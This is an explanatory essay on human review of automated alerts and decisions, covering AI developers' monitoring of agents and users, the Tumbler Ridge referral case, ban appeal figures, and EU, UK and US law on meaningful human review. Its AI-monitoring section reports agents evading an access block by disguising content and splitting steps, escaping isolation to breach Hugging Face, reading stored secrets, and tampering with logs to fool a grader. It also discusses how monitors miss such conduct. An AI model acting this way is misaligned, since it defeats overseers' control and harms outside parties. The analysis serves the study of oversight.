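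The Dutch reviewers knew they were making decisions about families but didn't know how the scores worked. The designers did, but may not have known what happened to the families or thought of it as their responsibility. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so adding the reviewer's signature to the designer's work would not have been enough. A manager who signed no cases could meet this condition by learning how the model selected families, following what happened to them, and accepting responsibility for the results.

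## How AI developers review automated alerts

An AI developer that reviews alerts has some advantages over a benefits agency. It usually builds the monitor, keeps the records behind each alert and employs the reviewers, so no vendor can withhold the basis of an alert from the reviewers. It also reviews events that have already happened, while a child welfare agency has to predict what a court will do. Developers monitor both the people who use their models and the models themselves, which increasingly work on company systems with little supervision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described both kinds of monitoring in some detail, partly because of two failures with serious consequences.

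### A monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's employees use AI agents to write and run code. These agents can access some of the company's internal systems, including the code for its safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors them. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the whole conversation, the agent's tool use and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). If the agent seems to have broken security rules or departed from what the user wanted, the monitor categorises the session, rates its severity and alerts staff, who investigate.

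In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many because employees were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as a model that consistently schemes.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read with care. But the review depends almost entirely on the monitor to catch problems. If the monitor read 20 million sessions, it sent staff a moderate alert for one session in 20,000. If one session in 100,000 contained a problem that it missed, 200 problems went unseen.

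OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, and some that nobody had reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If employees reported only ten problems, a monitor that misses a fifth of all problems would still have about a one in ten chance of catching all ten. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous problems, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

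A person who reviews one of these alerts can check it much more easily than a hotline worker can check a risk score. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, before switching to a permitted method. Anyone who reads the log can check whether this happened. The agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove its actions, but the log still records the actions themselves.

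After the review, OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the agent's behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers could repeatedly work around wrong scores without anyone fixing the software.

### When the monitor resembles the model it watches

OpenAI uses one of its own models to monitor its agents. Anthropic similarly uses versions of Claude as the classifiers that check customers' conversations with Claude for violations of its usage policy, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

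The monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent, because models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. If the agent fails to recognise that an action is forbidden, the monitor may fail too. Yorke's eight setups of a single model, for example, shared many errors.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 sessions. A monitor that misses a tenth of violations, whatever their cause, misses 10. But suppose the agent misunderstood the rule in 40 of the sessions, and the monitor makes the same mistake in half of those. The monitor then misses 20 of the 40 and 6 of the other 60, or 26 in all. Even a reviewer who judged every alert perfectly would find none of the 26, because the monitor raised no alerts for them.

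It would be worse if a model were deliberately hiding its conduct and the monitor shared its aims. OpenAI has found no evidence that its coding agents scheme or try to preserve themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the evidence comes from the monitor.

Using a related model also has advantages. It may be better at following the reasoning of a model like itself, and a company that used a competitor's model might have to send it confidential code. The monitor's task is also easier than the agent's, since it only has to notice problems. Shared blind spots matter less when an agent writes down that it is cheating. In a later investigation, OpenAI found that agents wrote very explicitly in their chains of thought about their attempts to deceive an automated grader, so an unrelated monitor would probably have been little better at spotting them.

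### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes several earlier occasions on which its staff learned that something was wrong:

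| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
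| 5 July | After heavy use by agents had brought down an internal service, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |

The worst of the breach took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI first found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

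The monitor OpenAI had described in March did not prevent this, because the company had used such monitoring mainly on internal coding and much less on research. OpenAI had said that the monitor missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but that figure covered only the coding agents. A developer can truthfully report almost complete coverage of one activity while monitoring a more dangerous one much less.

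An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise in early July that the board existed or that communication between the agents was significant.

The odds rule shows why this matters. Suppose that 1 percent of test runs involve a serious escape, and that three independent signals are each five times as common in those runs as in harmless ones. Someone who sees one signal should put the chance of an escape at about 5 percent, but someone who sees all three should put it at about 56 percent. If three teams each see a different signal, all of them might reasonably carry on. This example may be too kind to OpenAI, because some of its signals were strong on their own, such as when the team in May saw agents on the internet.

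OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. Staff responded quite forcefully on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet three days later.

The account of these decisions also depends largely on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That scope excludes what staff saw and decided in May, in June and on 5 July.

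### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to investigate, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

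On 27 June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. The June responders had traced their alert to something the agents were actually doing, so they could hardly have shown that it was false.

The run might still have continued. The June alert came from a network security tool and might not have been rated severe enough to page anyone. Staff might also have called it a false alarm, because agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look like hacking. OpenAI is still working out which behaviours require escalation, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on that list.

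The rule might have made more difference on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and responders did not begin to stop the runs until 17:37. If the alert had paged staff at once and they had paused the runs half an hour later, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets, but after they had been inside Hugging Face.

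Requiring conclusive proof that an alert is false before letting a run continue seems reasonable if a pause does little harm and an escape does a lot. If letting a real escape continue is 200 times as bad as pausing a harmless run, staff should pause whenever the chance of an escape is above about half a percent. But they also have to keep taking the alerts seriously. If they received 20 alerts a day and one in a thousand was real, they would see a real one about every 50 days. After weeks of false alarms, people facing a 30-minute deadline might look for a quick reason to dismiss the next one.

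OpenAI claims that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is untested. People who know how an incident unfolded can adjust a monitor until it catches that incident, so the test is whether it catches new ones without too many false alarms. A page also would not necessarily have stopped the run. The people who investigated the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, let the run continue.

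Future agents may also be harder to monitor. The agents in July tried to tamper with records of their own actions to fool the automated grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its monitors read, and it saw little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning would be much less useful if agents learned to leave their plans out of that reasoning.

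### An account flagged in June 2025

OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT users requires harder judgments about intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April 2026. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or send the case for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

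In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed her messages, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

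On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account. The ban had closed the case in OpenAI's records, but she had kept using ChatGPT, and staff who might have noticed her becoming more dangerous no longer knew which account to watch.

In a letter to Canadian ministers later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time. Outsiders cannot easily check this. The magazine Mother Jones has published some of Van Rootselaar's conversations about guns from the months before the attack, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). It isn't clear which conversations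 took place before the ban or which the reviewers read, so they are poor evidence of what the reviewers should have concluded.

More documents might settle the question, and British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce some of them, covering its policies and ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

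The reviewers probably saw only a small part of her life. The Decoder reports that she had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. The police could have combined the chats with evidence from elsewhere more easily than the reviewers could. This is a good reason to refer a case on weaker evidence than an arrest would need, because a referral passes the decision to someone who can find independent evidence.

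### A lower threshold for calling the police

O'Leary's letter also described new criteria for referrals. OpenAI now allows for the possibility that a user is dangerous even if the conversation doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

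Suppose that staff review 10,000 accounts that describe violence, and that ten of the users are planning an attack. With a high threshold for referral, staff might report 20 accounts to the police, including two of the ten. With a lower threshold, they might report 500, including seven. The lower threshold would give the police five more chances to prevent an attack, but staff would also report 475 more people who were not planning one.

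Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be unhappy people who had told a chatbot about something they would never do. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology can't reliably distinguish a writer plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks patterns across many sessions are better evidence than single statements. The article also raises the concern that people will stop confiding in chatbots about their mental health if they fear the authorities might find out.

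A low enough threshold for referrals could give the police more reports than they can review carefully, which is the same problem that a reviewer with too many alerts has. That risk matters even when weighed against eight deaths and five chances to prevent an attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) relays OpenAI's own figure of over 200 referrals from July to September 2026, or a little over two a day. That seems manageable, although the total doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

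It is hard to know whether OpenAI would refer the same account today, because the people who say so know what happened afterwards. A fairer test would have reviewers who had never heard of Tumbler Ridge apply the new criteria to a mix of old cases.

Lowering a threshold doesn't affect alerts that staff have already closed unless someone reopens them. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun to work with experts on the new criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts that it had already banned, but she mentions no such review in her letter.

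### Why staff did not act on the alerts

In June 2025 and again in June 2026, an automated system raised an alert, people investigated, and the company decided not to take the strongest action available. If anything, they gave the alerts too little weight, so excessive deference to a machine explains little here. The closest case to automation bias was between 7 and 19 July 2026, when staff received no alert that the agents had escaped again and nobody seems to have checked. This was in effect an omission error, but Forlini gives the simpler explanation that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

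The monitors' opacity doesn't explain much either. The reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case could read what the user had written, and the June responders could trace the network activity to a particular test. Both groups were unsure what the evidence meant, because a violent story can look like a plan and a real escape can look like part of a hacking test. A fuller explanation of why the monitor had raised the alert would probably not have resolved the doubt in either case.

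The threshold for action seems much more important. OpenAI cites it as the reason it did not call the police, and it changed the criteria. On 27 June, on-call staff may have had no clear threshold, since OpenAI is only now developing rules for which agent behaviour requires escalation. Without a rule, they had to decide for themselves whether to interrupt their colleagues' work.

People suing OpenAI over the shooting focus instead on who had the authority to decide. In lawsuits filed in September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that leaders vetoed this. They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denies this in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026),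 saying that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators don't report to him. British Columbia's lawsuit similarly alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

If these allegations are true, the employees who knew the case best lacked the power to act on it. In Allegheny County, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the most serious reports, whereas OpenAI staff seem to have needed approval to pass one on. OpenAI's arrangement makes much more sense if the company's main concern is needless reports to the police than if it is missing an attack.

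Words like "credible" and "imminent" in a standard for calling the police leave room for judgment, so two careful people could read the same chats and disagree about whether they met the standard. Whoever has the final say decides what it means. A leader reluctant to call the police for other reasons could say that the case fell short. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI put its reputation first, which Kwon disputes.

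Authority may also have been unclear in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return, which suggests that staff did not always know. But nobody has alleged that on-call staff wanted to stop the run in June and couldn't. From what OpenAI has published, those staff seem to have misjudged the risk, and another team held part of the relevant history.

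### Bans reversed on appeal

Developers review far more alerts about ordinary rule-breaking than about possible killings, and some publish figures on how often they reverse a ban. The table compares the earliest and latest half-years covered by Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
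|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

Most of the growth in bans is very recent. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* gives only 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. At 11.4 million in six months, Anthropic was banning about 44 accounts a minute. Reviewing each ban for one minute would take 190,000 hours, or about 180 people working full time for those six months. Automated systems therefore probably decide many of these cases, and in those cases a person may not look at the evidence until there is an appeal.

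The share of successful appeals is not the error rate for all bans. People who know they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so appealed bans should be wrong more often than average. But some innocent people never appeal, because they don't know how, don't expect an answer or open another account instead. If every overturned ban was a mistake and there were no others, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If all bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true number could be almost anywhere between these, or outside them if the people who heard the appeals made mistakes.

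The rise from 4.2 to 10.6 percent also does not prove that Anthropic's bans have become less accurate. The detection systems may have gotten worse, but the people who hear appeals may also have become more willing to disagree with those systems, which would be an improvement in oversight. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

Appeal figures can also leave out mistakes that a company corrects in bulk, because accounts restored without waiting for each user to complain may never appear among successful appeals. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, refers to a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved, though this is thin evidence.

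An appeal is also more informative when the user knows what led to the ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that the company may tell users the details of and reasons for an enforcement decision, and may reassess the decision if they appeal. A user who knows which conversation led to a ban can explain, for example, that it was part of a novel. If the user knows only that they broke the rules, the person who hears the appeal learns little that the first reviewer or the monitor didn't already know.

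Appeals can reveal only the mistakes that someone has a reason to contest. Nobody appeals a monitor's failure to flag them, or a decision by staff not to call the police after banning them. OpenAI's June 2025 decision on Van Rootselaar's account would appear in figures like these as a ban that nobody had overturned.

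## What the law counts as meaningful human review

AI developers are fairly free to decide how their staff review alerts. Banks, insurers and public agencies have less freedom, because several laws set conditions for automated decisions about people. Some of these laws apply only when no person was properly involved, which gives organisations a reason to have somebody sign off on decisions. Lawmakers, regulators and courts have therefore had to decide when a signature counts as meaningful human review.

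### When the score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

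Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organization can't avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

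Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

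The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejects that last argument. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are significant enough. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It found the effects significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, calculating it is already an automated decision.

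Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score whose basis it had never seen.

A bought-in score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs off on the decision. However, the CJEU did not examine how carefully the bank's employees worked. It relied on what was in effect an agreement rate, which can't show how careful they were. The ruling covers cases in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, raises the question of what this means in practice. A bank that refuses 99 percent of low-scoring applicants probably draws strongly on the score, but a bank that refuses 70 percent is a much less clear case.

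It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an agency that both calculates and uses a score. The court was worried about a gap between two organisations, which doesn't arise within a single agency. The main question for that agency may still be whether its reviewer did enough.

### Explanations and trade secrets

In a second case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). When the customer asked about the assessment, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

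An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the data about her, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same rule over about a year. The CJEU held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

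This is the counterfactual explanation from the benefits example. If that agency were in the EU and Article 22 applied, it might tell the claimant that lower recorded wages would have kept her from being flagged. She could then use her separate right to see her personal data, and might find that the payroll record belonged to another woman. The explanation must also describe what was "actually applied", so a convincing rationale that a language model wrote afterwards would not be enough if it misdescribed how the agency had produced the score.

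A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the sentencing judge learned how COMPAS weighed its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same one without the score. His statement is rather weak evidence that the score made no difference, since few of the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment mentioned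 an AI agent that had influenced them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin, but it doesn't bind other states.

The GDPR also has a gap. The right to an explanation that the CJEU described applies to people subject to solely automated decisions. If a reviewer does the job properly, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, and the person may lose that right. They can still ask for their data, but they could end up knowing less about the score because of the review.

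### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes this gap. It regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Its duties apply to providers, which develop the systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

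Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it is a modest goal. In Skitka's flight simulator study, teaching students about automation errors helped only a little. An organisation could satisfy this part of Article 14 by training its reviewers about automation bias, without knowing whether they catch more errors as a result. Green objects that oversight policies expect people to correct mistakes they mostly can't, and that objection applies here too.

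Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, until two people have separately verified it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the requirement, says that a second person who merely countersigns the first person's check doesn't satisfy it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

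Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask for an explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the person believes the decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The person keeps this right even when a human makes the decision, which might not be the case under the GDPR.

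The required explanation could still be thin. A bank might say that it treated the score as one factor among several, which explains the score's role but not what it was based on. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people should learn enough to recognise a violation of their rights, including which specific data the deployer used. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purpose, but BEUC campaigned for the right to explanation.

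### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The official reason is that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

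The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore keep using an old scoring model for almost four more years before it had to meet Article 14, and a bank that never significantly changed its model might never have to comply.

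The European Union also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter but leaves the general start date at 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so it seems to apply already. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole regulation except its outright bans. A bank would have a good argument that it owes no Article 86 explanation before December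 2027, though a court might disagree. In August, the lawyer Kowalski (2026) noted that the Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

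Britain also made it easier for organisations to use solely automated decisions. They no longer need one of the EU's three justifications unless the decisions involve especially sensitive data, such as health records. But they must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These duties don't apply if a human reviewer was meaningfully involved in the original decision. The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or what the reviewer has to understand, although ministers can add detail through regulations.

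California's definition is more specific. The state's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on significant decisions. These cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To count as involved, a person must:

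- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If nobody does all this, the business must notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. It must also explain, on request, the logic of the technology and how the business used the output, but it can withhold trade secrets. The regulations cover larger private businesses, not government agencies, so they wouldn't help the benefits claimant.

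### Doctors who must judge for themselves

Health insurance laws in several US states set requirements for the human reviewer. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include a computer, a nurse or an outside consultant.

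The director therefore doesn't need to know how a score works, but does need enough medical evidence to decide without it. This requirement seems sensible where the file contains good evidence, because a doctor can judge an X-ray and a medical history without understanding a model. It would work less well at a child welfare hotline, where the score summarises hundreds of records that no worker has time to read.

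States differ on how much of a coverage decision an automated system may make. California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make medical necessity decisions since January 2025. Since September 2025, Texas has barred the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. It is unclear whether a tool that only recommends a denial counts as making it in part. These state laws generally don't apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves, which fall under federal law.

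### The requirements compared

The table sets out what each law requires. In the EU and UK rows, "controller" means the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

| Law | What the reviewer must know | Authority the reviewer must have | What the affected person may learn | Who must prove that review took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The relevant data, and enough to be competent (from guidelines) | To change the decision (from guidelines) | Their data and, if the decision was solely automated, how the organisation reached it | The controller |
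| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | The system's limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | To disregard or override the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No specific rule, though deployers must keep system logs |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | The controller |
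| California regulations | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | The logic and use of the output, except trade secrets, if the rules apply | Not stated in the definition |
| *State v. Loomis* | The warnings about COMPAS | To sentence, with independent reasons | The score and the answers behind it, but not the weights | The defendant must show improper reliance |
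| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical facts | To decide on independent medical judgment | Nothing extra about the score | No specific rule |

The burden of proof matters most when the records are poor. The CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case that a controller must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's basic principles. Uber lost on this point in Amsterdam because it could not show that its staff had done enough to review its automated decisions. In Wisconsin, a defendant has to prove what influenced the judge, even though the judge may not know.

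### A reviewer who sees 87 out of 100

Suppose a reviewer sees a risk score of 87 out of 100, has two minutes, and may open the file and override the score. The case is a loan application, except in the Arizona example, where it is a request for treatment, and the Wisconsin example, where it is a criminal sentence.

The number is ambiguous. It could mean an 87 percent chance of default, or only that the applicant is riskier than 87 percent of the others. If 3 percent of borrowers default, an applicant riskier than 87 percent of the others is probably still very likely to repay. A reviewer who doesn't know which meaning is right fails California's first requirement. Once Article 14 applies, the provider would also fail if neither the system nor its instructions allowed the reviewer to find out. In Arizona, the ambiguity wouldn't matter if the medical director reached an independent conclusion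 from the file.

A reviewer who didn't open the file would clearly fail the California and Arizona standards, and would also fall short of the European guidelines unless the screen already showed everything relevant. The review would probably fail in Britain too, because the decision would rest almost entirely on the score, though the Act isn't explicit about this. A Wisconsin judge who had only the score could not give the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires.

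Neither the texts of these laws nor the CJEU's two judgments set a minimum review time, so two minutes isn't automatically too short if the reviewer opens the file. It may be enough for a one-page loan application. For a 200-page medical record, it allows 0.6 seconds a page, and the insurer would struggle to call that an individual review. Many cases will fall between these examples.

A reviewer's power to override the score helps the organisation under every test, but it isn't enough on its own. Under the European guidelines, a reviewer who routinely accepts the result without influencing it doesn't count. None of the tests sets a rate at which reviewers should disagree. If managers allow overrides but criticise the reviewers who make them, the reviewers have formal authority, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

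Under the SCHUFA ruling, even a proper human review might not take the case outside Article 22. If an outside credit company supplied the score and the bank refuses nearly everyone with an 87, the score probably counts as a decision before the reviewer sees it. The credit company would then owe the applicant an explanation and would need one of the three justifications for automated decisions.

### Automation bias as a surrender of discretion

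Public authorities also face judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. In British law, when Parliament gives a decision to an official, that official must actually make it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that existing principles could make some decisions affected by automation bias unlawful, although courts had not yet applied them this way.

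One legal principle forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance to decide a certain way. In *Lavender*, a case from 1970, a housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A reviewer who approves every recommendation with a score above 80 has arguably handed the decision to a model in a similar way.

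The authority could reply that the threshold is a policy that helps it treat people consistently. British courts accept this if officials remain willing to consider exceptions. The claimant would therefore need to show that the reviewer was unwilling to do so, and a high score followed by a signature doesn't show that.

Kazim and Tomlinson describe two other arguments. An official who looks only at the score may have ignored something relevant, or may not have found out enough about the case. These arguments are easier to make if the mistake is visible. The benefits claimant could point out that the date of birth on the payroll record isn't hers, and the court would not need to know why the reviewer missed it.

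The claim is much harder to prove if it depends on automation bias itself. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that sorts cases by risk, where officials then decide against everyone it marks as high-risk. Officials will rarely admit that they simply followed the computer, and may not realise that they did. The best evidence is likely to be a pattern across many decisions, which a claimant can find only if the authority collects detailed enough data and makes it available.

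Even with good data, a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that reviewers stopped thinking. Review times would be better evidence, but Cigna's became public only because ProPublica obtained internal documents.

A court also can't assume that officials defer to computers. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which a total of 2,854 participants considered whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction, and the researchers attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants in the first two experiments were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm, and the civil servants in the third were less likely to. The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants wary.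 Officials who had used a reliable system for years might behave differently.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a low prediction when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. An authority's overall agreement rate could hide this, because reviewers might question the score for some people and accept it for others. A claimant would need the agreement rate for each group and evidence that the cases were otherwise similar.

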